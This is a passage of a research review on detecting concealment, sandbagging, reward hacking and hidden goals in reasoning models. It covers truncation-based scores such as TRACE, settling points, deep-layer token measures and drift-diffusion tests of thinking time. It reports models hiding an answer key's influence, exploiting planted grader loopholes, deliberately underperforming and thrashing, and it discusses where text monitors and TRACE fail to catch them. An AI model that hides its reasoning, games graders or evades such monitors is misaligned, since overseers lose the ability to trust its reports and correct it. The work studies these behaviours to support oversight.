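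The examples in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* suggest why concealment might take so few tokens. On an anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash worked out that A was correct, noted that the supposed answer key gave C, and decided to follow the key. Its visible answer was just the letter C, so leaving out the key's influence took no extra reasoning. In another case, DeepSeek-R1 invented a medical explanation for the hinted answer, but the explanation appeared only in the visible answer, so a count of reasoning tokens would miss it.

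A model can omit something without trying to deceive. Training may have taught models to give tidy answers that don't describe how they reached them. But gpt-oss-120b sometimes deliberately planned in its reasoning what to leave out of its answer, and this planning could fit in a sentence or two.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model sandbags when it deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Developers or regulators might then underestimate its abilities and allow it more freedom than is safe. No published experiment appears to compare how many reasoning tokens a model uses when it fails on purpose with how many it uses when it does its best. Morales and colleagues list sandbagging among the behaviors that future work should test.

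Deception could plausibly lengthen or shorten a model's thinking. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applies a method that psychologists use to catch people who fake symptoms. On 100 questions with four options each, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 right. Someone who gets only 10 right has almost certainly recognized many of the correct answers and avoided them. A model that sandbags this way has to solve each problem and then choose a wrong answer, so it might think longer than an honest one.

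But when told to underperform, the small models in that study favored particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. A model that always picks B doesn't need to read the question, so its chain of thought could be very short. A more capable model might also decide at the start of a test to skip the hard problems, and its short traces would look the same as those of a model that gives up because it can't solve them.

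An evaluator is better placed than most overseers to find out whether a model thinks longer when it deceives, because a test can be repeated. The evaluator could give a model the same questions with and without a reason to do badly, such as a notice that a high score will lead to retraining, and record the scores and token counts. A drop in the score would be stronger evidence of sandbagging than a change in the token count. The token counts might help show whether the model had worked out the correct answers to the questions it got wrong.

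## Finding shortcuts by where the answer settles

A model that copies an answer can still write a full-length solution to go with it, so its token count may look ordinary.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* gives an example from a model that learned to exploit leaked answers to mathematics problems. The correct answer appeared before each question and looked like a problem number. One question concerns a horse that earns and spends carrots as it jumps around a chessboard, and the number in front is 0. In its reasoning, the model calculates that the horse earns 128 carrots and spends 126 on rent, a gain of 2. It decides that such a path is possible, but then concludes that the most the horse can earn is 0. The reasoning never mentions the number in front of the question.

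An overseer can test how much of the chain of thought the model needed by cutting it at several places and making the model answer at each cut. The settling point is the place where the answer stops changing. If the model gives its final answer before it has written anything, the reasoning that follows can't be how it found the answer.

### Forcing an early answer

The overseer forces an answer by giving the model its original prompt and the first part of its reasoning, then adding the marker that closes the reasoning and the opening words of an answer. The model has to complete the answer from the reasoning it has so far. The overseer must be able to write into the chain of thought, so a customer who sees only a summary or a token count can't do this.

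In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) made three open-weight models give an answer after every sentence of their reasoning. They left out cases where the model could answer correctly with no reasoning. In gpt-oss-20b, confidence tended to jump at a single sentence, and the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. It came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in gpt-oss-20b, but often after only 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model. An overseer who expected the timing seen in gpt-oss would therefore suspect an honest Gemma model of cheating.

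The overseer also has to decide what to compare the forced answers with. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) warns against confusing the correct answer, the model's final answer, and the answer it prefers at a given moment. For catching reward hacking, a better standard than any of these is whether the forced answer would earn the reward. A grader with a loophole may reward many different wrong answers, and a model could switch among them without ever doing the task.

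### How TRACE works

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* turns this idea into a score called TRACE, short for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It has five steps:

1. Take a response that earned the reward, and cut its chain of thought at several percentages of its length.
2. Force an answer at each cut. In mathematics, the researchers drew five answers per cut, because a model can answer differently each time. In code, they drew one program.
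3. Work out the expected reward at each cut. In mathematics, this is the share of the five answers that the grader accepts. In code, it is the share of tests that the program passes, or 1 if it triggers a loophole in the grader.
4. Plot expected reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and measure the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score. (It has nothing to do with the curve behind AUROC.)
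5. Flag the response if its score is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning.

Suppose an honest solver and a model with a leaked answer each write 2,000 reasoning tokens and get the same problem right. The table shows how many of five forced answers earn the reward at each point where the reasoning is cut off.

| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
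|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solver | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Model with the leaked answer | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Connecting the points with straight lines gives an area of 0.34 for the honest solver and 0.94 for the other model. Given an average of 0.40 before training, the overseer would flag only the other model's response, even though both responses have the same number of tokens.

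When all the forced answers fail before the settling point and succeed after it, the score is 1 minus the settling point. An answer that settles 70% of the way through scores 0.3, and one that settles at the start scores 1.

The threshold relies on the assumption that, before reinforcement learning, the model mostly succeeds on easy problems, so its average reflects how much reasoning easy problems need. If the trained model needs an even smaller share of its reasoning on harder problems, it has probably found another way to get the reward.

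### Four planted loopholes

The researchers tested TRACE by planting loopholes in the training of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and a Llama model.

| | Leak in the prompt | Flaw in the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question like a problem number | The grader accepts any negative number |
| Code | The prompt includes a correct solution, tells the model not to use it, and asks it to admit cheating if it does | The grader accepts any program that contains the word "else" |

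The researchers trained each model until it earned more reward than a model trained on the same task without the loophole. To identify responses that exploited the loophole, they either replaced the leaked answers with wrong ones and checked whether the model then failed, or regraded the response with the loophole closed.

For comparison, they had larger Qwen2.5 models (72 billion parameters for mathematics, 32 billion for code) read the reasoning and look for signs of cheating. They scored both methods by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged.

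TRACE beat the text monitors by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in code. One test mixed a 3-billion-parameter model's responses to leaky and clean problems, after the model had trained only on leaky ones. In mathematics, TRACE scored close to 1.0 while the text monitor leveled off near 0.7. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1. TRACE also worked when only some of the training problems had a loophole. When about a quarter of them had leaked answers, or half had the negative-number flaw, its score quickly rose above 0.8 and stayed ahead of the monitor's.

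The negative-number loophole shows why reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal a shortcut. In one response, the model works through an equation, concludes that n is 22, and then answers −22. The reasoning looks like any other attempt until the minus sign appears. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer reveals the shortcut, because the answer is negative at every cutoff point.

In the same experiments, the average length of the reasoning didn't distinguish a model that was learning to cheat from one that wasn't, because it changed in much the same way in both as training went on. The TRACE score rose sharply in the first model once it began cheating and stayed flat in the second.

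These results are strong, but the comparison favors TRACE in some ways. The text monitors were open-weight models from 2024, and a current frontier model would probably read the reasoning better. Even that may not be enough, since raising the monitor from 14 to 72 billion parameters made little difference, and monitors of every size had more trouble catching stronger cheating models. F1 also depends on how common cheating is in the test, so both methods would score lower on an agent that rarely cheats.

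### When no one can check the answer

TRACE needs a grader that can score every forced answer. An overseer of a working agent often has no such grader, because no one knows yet whether the agent's decision was right.

In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the reward with the model's own final answer. They gave a small Qwen2.5 model 50 grade-school mathematics problems, once normally and once with the correct answer as a hint. They recorded the earliest point in the reasoning at which at least four of five forced answers matched the model's final one. The median was 73% of the way through without the hint and 3% with it. This measure separated the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.878, and 0.931 on the 40 problems the model got right both times.

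The second figure shows that wrong answers alone didn't produce the difference, since removing them made the separation clearer. In the four cases where the model had the hint and still answered wrongly, its answers settled late, like those of a model struggling with a problem without a shortcut.

Shen and colleagues did not train the model to cheat, and they left the hint in the prompt when they forced the model to answer. They therefore showed that the model can give an answer immediately when the prompt contains it, but not that it would have hidden its use of the hint. Their method also can't distinguish a forbidden source from a legitimate one. For example, an agent should settle on an order number at once if the customer's email states it.

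### Looking for a loophole no one has described

A developer usually doesn't know what loopholes a training environment contains. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* suggests using TRACE scores to find them. The researchers took a model trained on data with leaks in some problems and used a standard clustering method to sort its responses into two groups by TRACE score alone. They then gave another language model samples from both groups and asked how they differed. It correctly identified the leak, which was the number in front of the question. When the researchers grouped the responses by the text monitor's verdicts instead, the language model didn't find the leak.

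However, the language model had been told that the data contained hacking cases and that these typically had hints at the beginning of the question, so it only had to recognize a loophole that someone had already described. The comparison with the text monitor still suggests that TRACE produced the more informative groups. A convincing test would leave out the description and use a loophole harder to spot than a stray number.

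### Early answers without cheating

The most obvious innocent reason for an early answer is that the model already knew the answer. If a question needs only recall, the first forced answer will be right and the TRACE score will be close to 1. The method therefore suits tasks that the model can't do without working through them.

Questions with only a few options raise the score because a model that knows nothing can still earn the reward by guessing. An honest solver that settles on its answer 70% of the way through its reasoning scores 0.3 on an open-ended problem. On a yes-or-no question, it would also guess correctly half the time before that point, so it would score 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.65. The threshold therefore has to come from questions with the same number of options. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* also reports that models relied less on their reasoning after training on multiple-choice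 questions and logic puzzles with a fixed set of answers, probably because they had learned to guess.

Habitual overthinking has a similar effect. Suppose a model needs 700 tokens to solve a problem and writes 1,000, so it settles at 70% and scores 0.3. If training gives it the habit of rechecking everything, it might write 2,000 tokens for the same problem. It then settles at 35% and scores 0.65, although finding the answer took the same work. The researchers suggest measuring this inflation on questions known to be free of loopholes. An overseer could also record the settling point in tokens, which is 700 in both cases.

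Overthinking on this scale is common. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (Zhai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested four reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems. On average, a model could skip the last 61% to 93% of the steps in a correct solution and still give the right answer. In six of the eight combinations of model and problem set, the first step alone was typically enough. Even on the hardest competition problems, the models could skip 46% to 85% of their steps.

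The answer often wasn't in the text at that point. When Zhai and colleagues gave the same partial solutions to GPT-4o-mini, it could do without only 31% to 60% of the text. The difference was largest for a Qwen3 model, which could do without 91% of its own text, while GPT-4o-mini could do without only 31% to 34% of it. Zhai and colleagues think the Qwen3 model is unusually good at reading its own style. It might also have recalled the answer or worked it out without writing anything down. Whatever the reason, an overseer who forces answers from a different model will get a different settling point.

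A model can also settle early because of an honest mistake. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined a model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions about pictures. In 33.8% of them, the model had settled on the wrong option by the middle of its reasoning and kept it to the end. TRACE would not flag these cases, since it considers only responses that earned the reward, but the version based on the model's own answer would.

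Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) give the clearest evidence against treating early settling as a general sign of dishonesty, in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*. They used chains of thought that people had labeled as faithful or unfaithful. On 633 examples from two small models, forced answers changed more from one cut to the next when the reasoning was unfaithful. They should have changed less if the model already had its answer and the unfaithful reasoning had no effect on it. As a sign of unfaithful reasoning, steady answers had an AUROC of 0.374, worse than guessing. Among wrong answers, steadiness was no better than chance as a signal in either direction. GPT-4o-mini did better by reading the text, with an AUROC of 0.782 on the full set of 1,303 examples.

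Angdembay and colleagues suggest, to explain a related measure, that a model that can really solve a problem can often still reach the answer when part of its written work is missing. That explanation may apply here too. Their result doesn't contradict TRACE, because unfaithful explanations are a much broader category than hacks, and the two models weren't trained to write long reasoning. But TRACE works on problems that are too hard to solve quickly, and an overseer can't assume that ordinary questions are that hard.

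### Cheating that the test would miss

Some loopholes take work to exploit. One TRACE experiment disguised the leaked answer as a calculation of up to three steps, such as 3 × 3 + 3 instead of 12. A 7-billion-parameter model took longer to learn these hacks but eventually earned nearly the full reward with all of them. Forced answers would succeed later in such cases, because the model has to do the calculation first. It also has to write the calculation down, and the 72-billion-parameter text monitor caught the hacks that needed more work. The monitor missed the direct hints, where TRACE is strongest, so the two methods complement each other.

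For complicated loopholes, the researchers suggest letting the model finish its reasoning in a few words instead of cutting it off completely. If the model can finish that quickly, it probably didn't need the rest of its reasoning.

A cheating model might also write no reasoning at all. The smallest Qwen model wrote none after it learned that any program containing "else" would pass, which left nothing for TRACE to cut or a monitor to read. A plain token count would have caught this, since the count drops to zero.

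The threshold is another weak point. It is the starting model's average score, which is too high if that model already exploits leaks. Suppose honest responses average 0.40 and hacks average 0.94. If 30% of the starting model's successes are hacks, the threshold becomes 0.56, and hacks that score between 0.40 and 0.56 go undetected. The researchers recommend setting the threshold on a small set of problems that people have checked for leaks, or using a percentile instead of an average. They also expect that a model trained to keep its TRACE score low would learn to delay its answers.

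### What the test costs

Forcing answers takes far more computation than counting tokens. Shen and colleagues cut the reasoning every 30 tokens and drew five answers each time, so a 3,000-token chain of thought would need about 500 forced answers. They consider this acceptable for an audit but too slow for monitoring an agent in real time. An overseer could avoid most of this computation by trying a few early cuts first and adding more only if the results are unclear.

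Developers who can see inside the model have a faster option. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on the internal states that a coding model already computes as it writes. Combined with simple features of the finished files, it separated shortcuts from honest attempts at the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds. But the detector learned from 133,009 labeled examples, and Jiang and colleagues had to tell the model to cheat to get enough examples of shortcuts, because it took them less than 1% of the time under a neutral prompt. TRACE needs no examples of cheating, which makes it more useful against hacks no one has seen before.

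### Reasoning that continues after the decision

The settling point can also help explain what ordinary long reasoning is for. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of guessing a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: forcing the model to answer early, having Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text so far, and training probes, which are small programs that predict the answer from the model's internal states. Most of the researchers work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models.

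They tested DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond contains graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. On the recall questions, the probes and forced answers were often right from the beginning, but the reader could not get an answer from the text until much later. On the science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers also measured how differently the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227.

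In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident of the final answer before the model had written a word. The model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater*, a shorter account of the study, calls this reasoning "performative" but says the word isn't meant to imply deception. Training rewards correct answers, so the model has no particular reason to indicate when it has one. An overseer therefore can't infer an agent's motives from the fact that it decided early.

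Words such as "wait" were partly informative. In 215 of 522 responses by DeepSeek-R1 to recall questions, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. These responses contained fewer than half as many changes of direction per step as the others. So a model that reconsiders is more likely to be truly uncertain, although individual changes of direction didn't reliably coincide with changes in the probe's prediction.

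The probes need access to the model's internal states and a set of completed responses to learn from. They predict the model's final answer well enough to stop its reasoning early. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 when the probe's confidence reached 95% cut its token use by 68% on the recall questions while keeping 97% of its accuracy. On the science questions, it cut token use by 33% with no loss of accuracy. No one in this study tested whether the probes could detect cheating.

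Reasoning after the decision may still affect the answer. Scalena and colleagues tested this by altering numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump in confidence, the model kept its answer 95% of the time, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before the jump. When they altered 50%, it kept its answer 72% of the time for later numbers and 27% for earlier ones. The comparison isn't quite even, because when they altered the earlier numbers they also removed the later reasoning, where the model might have noticed the errors. The later text also had some influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in more than a quarter of the runs.

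The timing of an answer also doesn't show what caused it. As *Drop the Act* (2026) points out, a model can write a valid proof and then restate it at length. The restatement is unnecessary, but the model may still have found the answer through the proof.

### Tokens that need the deeper layers

Another alternative to measuring the length of the text is to estimate how much processing the network needs to predict each token. A language model passes every token through a stack of layers, and researchers can read off a provisional prediction of the next word after each layer. For easy words such as "and", the prediction stops changing early in the stack. For the number after an equals sign, it may keep changing almost to the end.

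*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) calls a token "deep-thinking" if the model's prediction doesn't come close to its final form until roughly the last 15% of the layers. In gpt-oss-120b, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. A response's score is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking. Anyone with the model's weights can calculate it during normal operation, without forcing any answers, but an outside customer can't.

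Chen and colleagues tested eight versions of open-weight reasoning models on four sets of difficult questions. They sorted each model's responses into five groups by their share of deep-thinking tokens and compared the groups' accuracy. Responses with a larger share were usually more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.687 across the 32 combinations of model and question set. The correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy was −0.594, which fits the earlier evidence that longer answers are more often wrong.

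Length was nearly as strong a signal as the share of deep-thinking tokens, but its direction was less consistent. The share's correlation with accuracy had the wrong sign in 2 of the 32 combinations, and by a large margin in only one. The correlation for length reversed for gpt-oss-120b at low effort, where longer responses were more accurate on three of the four sets. All these correlations compare averages of large groups, so they overstate how well either measure predicts the accuracy of a single response.

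The measure could be practical because it works early in a response. Chen and colleagues started 48 responses to each question, measured the share in the first 50 tokens of each, and completed only the half with the highest shares. On one mathematics competition, a majority vote among the completed responses from gpt-oss-120b was 94.7% accurate, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48, and took about half the compute.

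Researchers have so far shown only that deep-thinking tokens predict correct answers, not whether they expose cheating. Copying a leaked number might take little computation in the deeper layers, but inventing a plausible solution that leads to it could take a lot.

### The shortest reasoning that is enough

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, define a question's difficulty for a model as the least reasoning the model needs to answer it correctly. To measure this, they force the model to answer after every reasoning step and find the first step at which the answer is correct. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, a Qwen3 model wrote an average of 372.5 steps but needed 29.9 by this measure.

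The extra steps often led the model away from a correct answer. It finished with the right answer 58.3% of the time, but would have reached 91.7% if stopped at its first correct answer. The second figure is inflated because it counts any correct answer the model passed through, including lucky guesses. Luck probably isn't the main reason for the gap, though. In tests with pictures, models lost a correct answer more often on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), even though guessing is easier when the options are given.

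A model may therefore not keep its first correct answer. In the picture tests, the chance that a model was still right fell to about 20% after roughly 100 more steps. An answer can also look settled before it is. When Caldarella and colleagues stopped models whose answer had stayed the same for five steps, average accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%, so some of those wrong answers would have become right with more steps. An overseer who suspects cheating should look at the whole curve, since a single early success may be an accident.

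This measure requires knowing the correct answer and being able to make the agent answer early, so it can't be used to judge a live decision. It hasn't been used to predict cheating either. It may be most useful before an agent is deployed, when an evaluator could measure how much reasoning the agent needs for each kind of task. That would indicate the difficulty of the work better than the number of tokens the agent habitually writes.

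## Do models hesitate when goals conflict?

A customer-service agent may have instructions both to please customers and to protect the company's money. These goals conflict when a customer with a weak claim asks for a refund. If models think longer in such cases, an overseer could use long reasoning traces to find decisions where an agent's goals conflict, perhaps including goals that nobody gave it. The idea comes from research on people, who tend to slow down when a choice is close.

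### Why close choices take longer

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with a drift-diffusion model, in which the decision-maker accumulates evidence until it favors one option strongly enough. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, write it as

dZ(t) = μ dt + σ dW(t)

Z is the balance of evidence between options x and y, and it starts at zero. The drift, μ, is the average speed at which Z moves toward x. The better x is compared with y, the larger μ is. The last term adds random noise of strength σ. The decision-maker chooses x if Z reaches an upper barrier, B, and y if it reaches −B first.

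The average time to a decision is (B/μ) × tanh(μB/σ²), where tanh rises from 0 toward 1 as its input grows. With no drift, the average is B²/σ². The table shows the results for B = 10 and σ = 1.

| Drift toward x | Average time | Chance of choosing x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 92 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 76 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 48 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 33 | 99.8% |

A decision between equal options takes three times as long as one with a drift of 0.3. But the drift depends only on the difference between the options, so two strong goals that nearly cancel out produce the same delay as two options the decision-maker hardly cares about. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues note that the slowness of choices between nearly equal options looks paradoxical to an economist, because people spend the most time where the choice matters least. Their explanation is that discovering indifference takes longer than recognizing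 a clear preference. Blitz chess players also slow down when choosing between nearly equal moves.

Greater caution also makes decisions take longer. If B doubles to 20, the average time at a drift of 0.1 rises from 76 to 193, even though the options are the same. Raising an agent's effort setting may work in much the same way.

Scalena and colleagues found sudden jumps in confidence during chains of thought, which shows that a chain of thought is not literally a drift-diffusion process. The theory is still useful if models take longer to make close choices, whatever the reason.

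### What response times reveal about preferences

An overseer can't always tell what an agent prefers from what it chooses most often, as an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues shows. Someone chooses repeatedly between a sure payment of 1 and a lottery ticket that pays 20 one time in 20. Their attitude to risk varies, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. On average they still value the ticket more, because they prefer it by a large margin the other 40% of the time.

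Response times can prevent this mistake. Suppose an agent chooses x with probability p. Let Fx(t) be the share of its x choices that it makes within time t, and Fy(t) the same for y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues proved that the agent values x at least as much as y, on average, if

p × Fx(t) ≥ (1 − p) × Fy(t) for every t

The test establishes a preference for x if, within every time limit the overseer could pick, the agent has chosen x at least as often as y. Say an agent chooses x in 60 of 100 runs. If by 1,000 tokens it has chosen x in 20 runs and y in 10, and x is also ahead at every other limit, the test establishes a preference for x. If y is ahead at 1,000 tokens, the test is inconclusive. The test is also rightly inconclusive for the lottery, because the quickest choices are all for the ticket but the sure payment is ahead by the end.

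The proof doesn't require the overseer to know how the noise is distributed, but it makes other assumptions:

- The agent faces the same two options many times and sometimes chooses each.
- The noise in how much it values them averages out to zero.
- It decides faster when the difference in value at that moment is larger.

If the noise is also symmetric, response times can reveal a preference between two options that the agent has never had to compare. Suppose it picks supplier Z over X 80% of the time, and Z over Y 90% of the time. If it takes longer to choose Z over X than Z over Y, X must be closer to Z in value, so the agent prefers X to Y. The times to compare are those at the (1 − p)/p percentile, where p is the share of the time the agent picks Z, rather than the averages. This is the 25th percentile for Z over X and the 11th for Z over Y.

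These methods suit AI agents better than people in one respect, because an evaluator can rerun a model from exactly the same starting point, while a person remembers the last attempt. The assumption about speed is more doubtful for AI agents because a chain of thought consists largely of working things out, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues caution that the time people spend reading or working out consequences may not follow the same pattern.

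### Choosing between equally offensive posts

*Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (Davidson, 2025) tested whether models think longer about close choices when there is no correct answer. People and models decided which of two invented social media posts was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. The posts differed in the slur they contained, if any, and in features such as the topic, the author's apparent race and gender, the replies and the number of likes. Each of 1,854 people judged 15 pairs, and the models judged the same pairs. The study covered three models in 2025 and six by November 2026.

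When both posts in a pair contained the same slur, or neither had one, people took 31% longer than on other pairs. The models' reasoning was between 51% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 306% (Qwen 3.5 9B) longer. Pairs with different slurs of similar severity also took more effort. Grok 4 used over ten times as many tokens to compare a homophobic post with a racist one as it did to compare a racist post with one that had no slur.

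This is good evidence that closeness lengthens reasoning, because Davidson controlled how close the posts were instead of inferring it from the times. It doesn't show that evidence builds up as in a drift-diffusion model. Davidson suggests that people and models look at the slur first and consider other features only if the slur doesn't settle the matter. Summaries of Gemini's reasoning fit this account: the post's topic came up in 95% of cases where the slurs matched and 78% of cases where they differed, and replies and likes also came up more often when the slurs matched.

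The experiment also doesn't show that models slow down when goals conflict, because the models had only one policy to apply. People took longest over pairs of posts with mild language or no slurs, where neither post was an obvious violation. An overseer would have been wrong to read those delays as a sign of a serious dilemma.

For single decisions, the correlation between a model's token count and a person's time was only 0.15 to 0.19. It rose to between 0.85 and 0.93 when Davidson averaged the decisions for each combination of slurs. Averaging random groups of decisions didn't raise it, so token counts help show which kinds of case people find hard. They may also help identify cases for human review. Depending on the model, agreement with the person was 75% to 95% on the fifth of pairs where the model reasoned least, but 51% to 63% on the fifth where it reasoned most, not far above the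 50% expected by chance.

### When thinking changes the choice

A drift-diffusion model assumes that the decision-maker has a fixed preference and thinks in order to discover it. *Think Before You Lie*, a Google DeepMind paper, found that a language model's thinking can also change which option it chooses.

The researchers gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for an analysis that a teammate produced. The user can correct the manager and lose a raise, or accept the praise and say nothing. The raise varied from $1,000 to $100,000. They either made the model recommend an option immediately or had it deliberate first, for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no stated length.

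When forced to answer at once, the models favored honesty about 80% of the time, and they tended to be less honest the more they stood to lose by it. Deliberating made them more honest, and deliberating longer generally had a larger effect. Gemini 3 Flash also became more honest when it reasoned, but its effort setting made almost no difference. People seem to respond in the opposite way, since earlier experiments found that time pressure makes them more honest.

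In this experiment the researchers mostly controlled the length of the reasoning and measured the choice. An overseer has to infer what the agent was weighing from the length. Suppose an agent would have recommended a lie at first but recommends honesty after 64 sentences of reasoning. The longer reasoning then helped produce the honest answer, so the overseer can't treat its length as a neutral measure of how close the choice was. On some models, an overseer who shortens the reasoning to save money might also get less honest advice.

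Deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. The researchers reworded the dilemmas, drew new responses to the same prompt, and added random noise to the models' internal states. Each change turned deceptive answers into honest ones much more often than the reverse. The researchers suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of a model's internal space, so a disturbance is more likely to push the model out of them.

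Part of the difference could come from how often a model answers honestly. If it answered every dilemma honestly on 80% of runs, a new run would reverse 80% of its deceptive answers and only 20% of its honest ones, even if neither kind was inherently unstable.

Another test is harder to explain this way. The researchers took cases where deliberation had changed the model's answer, half toward honesty and half toward deception, and forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning. The model stayed with a deceptive answer for fewer sentences at a time than with an honest one. Traces that ended in deception also switched between honest and deceptive answers more often and settled later. In the reward hacks that TRACE detects, the model settles on its answer early, so neither early nor late settling is a general sign of dishonesty.

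Reading the reasoning did little to help spot the deceptive recommendations. The researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash traces from a Gemma model, cut off before they revealed the decision. Gemini correctly predicted about 97% of the honest recommendations but only 53% of the deceptive ones. Many traces read like balanced lists of pros and cons.

Unlike the models that Morales and colleagues instructed to lie, these models were free to choose. But they were only advising someone else to deceive, and a model might behave differently when it would itself benefit.

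### Calculating 24 and writing 48

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report that accompanies the model, describes a more dramatic kind of wavering that Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In one transcript from training, the model works out that the area of a triangle is 24 square centimeters but keeps writing 48. It corrects itself in capital letters, writes that a demon must have possessed it, and finally answers 48.

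The cause was a mistake in the training data, which listed 48 as the answer to this problem, so the model had earned more reward for giving it. Anthropic traced the wrong answer to a pattern of internal activity that promotes writing "48". This pattern was already active while the model was processing the problem.

The model's reasoning conflicted with something it had learned in training, and this produced a long, repetitive trace. But the model was not torn between two goals, so the trace doesn't show that a hidden goal would reveal itself in the same way. In a later system card, for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported thrashing over ordinary details such as variable names in code. Anthropic now thinks that many kinds of memorized sequences can cause thrashing, not just wrong answers.

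Thrashing is also very rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, around 70% less often than for Opus 4.6, and doesn't expect it to be common in normal use. It is hard to identify even from a model's internal activity. In Opus 4.6, an internal feature representing panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but also during many other long chains of thought that showed no sign of distress.

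Models can go around in circles with no conflict of this kind:

- *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* tested DeepSeek-R1 on sentences that people find confusing. The model often alternated between answers and repeated exact phrases, and it did the same on simpler sentences meant as a comparison.
- Mythos Preview tried 847 times to get a result from a broken tool that returned no output.
- In *CLASHarness*, Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in 13.5% of rounds at low effort and 3.0% at high effort, because repetitive reasoning used up its limited number of steps.

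Someone reading these traces could probably tell a broken tool from a memorized number. Someone who saw only the token counts could not.

### Conflicts that cause no delay

Contradictory instructions are a more ordinary source of conflict. In its guide to GPT-5.5, OpenAI warns that they can lead to overthinking at higher effort settings. It gives the same warning about tasks with unclear stopping points or unrestricted access to tools, so overseers can't identify the cause from a long trace alone.

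An agent may also resolve a conflict without weighing anything. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) describes theories in moral psychology in which some values act as vetoes. Someone who will never break a promise doesn't need to calculate what they would gain by breaking one. If a model treats one of its goals this way, it can decide quickly even when the goals are completely opposed.

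A model can also rank its values consistently enough that few choices between them are close. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between changes it had suggested to its own treatment and outcomes that reflected its trained values. It chose the changes over minor helpfulness, such as saving a user several hours, 83% of the time, but over avoiding a minor harm only 12% of the time. When Anthropic asked each question 30 times in different ways, only 8% of the answers differed from the model's majority answer. Anthropic didn't measure thinking time, but the drift-diffusion model would predict mostly quick decisions from a model this consistent.

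### An experiment to separate the explanations

Nearly equal options, uncertain facts and conflicting goals could all make an agent think longer. An evaluator would have to vary them one at a time to tell which caused a delay. A settled hidden goal that outweighs everything else should cause no delay.

To test whether the purchasing agent from earlier has a hidden preference for supplier A, the evaluator could offer it the same goods from both suppliers, make supplier B cheaper by different amounts, and run each version many times. The table shows what the drift-diffusion model predicts if the hidden preference is worth $4,000 to the agent. The predictions use the same barrier and noise as before and assume that each $1,000 changes the drift by 0.05.

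| How much cheaper B is | Unbiased agent: average time | Unbiased agent: chooses A | Biased agent: average time | Biased agent: chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 100 | 50% | 48 | 98% |
| $2,000 | 76 | 12% | 76 | 88% |
| $4,000 | 48 | 2% | 100 | 50% |
| $6,000 | 33 | under 1% | 76 | 12% |

At a difference of $2,000, the two agents take equally long and usually make opposite choices. Comparing times across all the prices reveals the hidden preference, because it moves the difference at which the agent takes longest from $0 to $4,000. If the preference were worth far more than any discount in the test, or worked as a veto, the agent would choose A quickly every time and its thinking time would have no peak.

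The evaluator could test whether uncertainty about facts explains the delay by giving the agent verified information about anything it might be unsure of, such as each supplier's delivery record. If the extra thinking disappears, the agent was probably thinking longer because it lacked that information.

To separate the effect of conflict from that of closeness, the evaluator would need another comparison. In one version, the suppliers would differ only in how they split the bill between goods and delivery, so the agent would have only one goal, saving money. In the other, one supplier would be cheaper and the other safer. The evaluator would adjust both versions until the agent chose each supplier about half the time. If the choice between money and safety still took longer, the conflict might be adding thinking time beyond what closeness explains. But two goals also give the agent more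 to consider, so the evaluator would need a third version, in which the cheaper supplier is also the safer one, to measure how much thinking time a second goal adds when it agrees with the first.

In all these tests, the number of tokens before the model settles on a decision would be a better measure than the length of the full trace, because the models in *Think Before You Lie* decided long before they finished reasoning.

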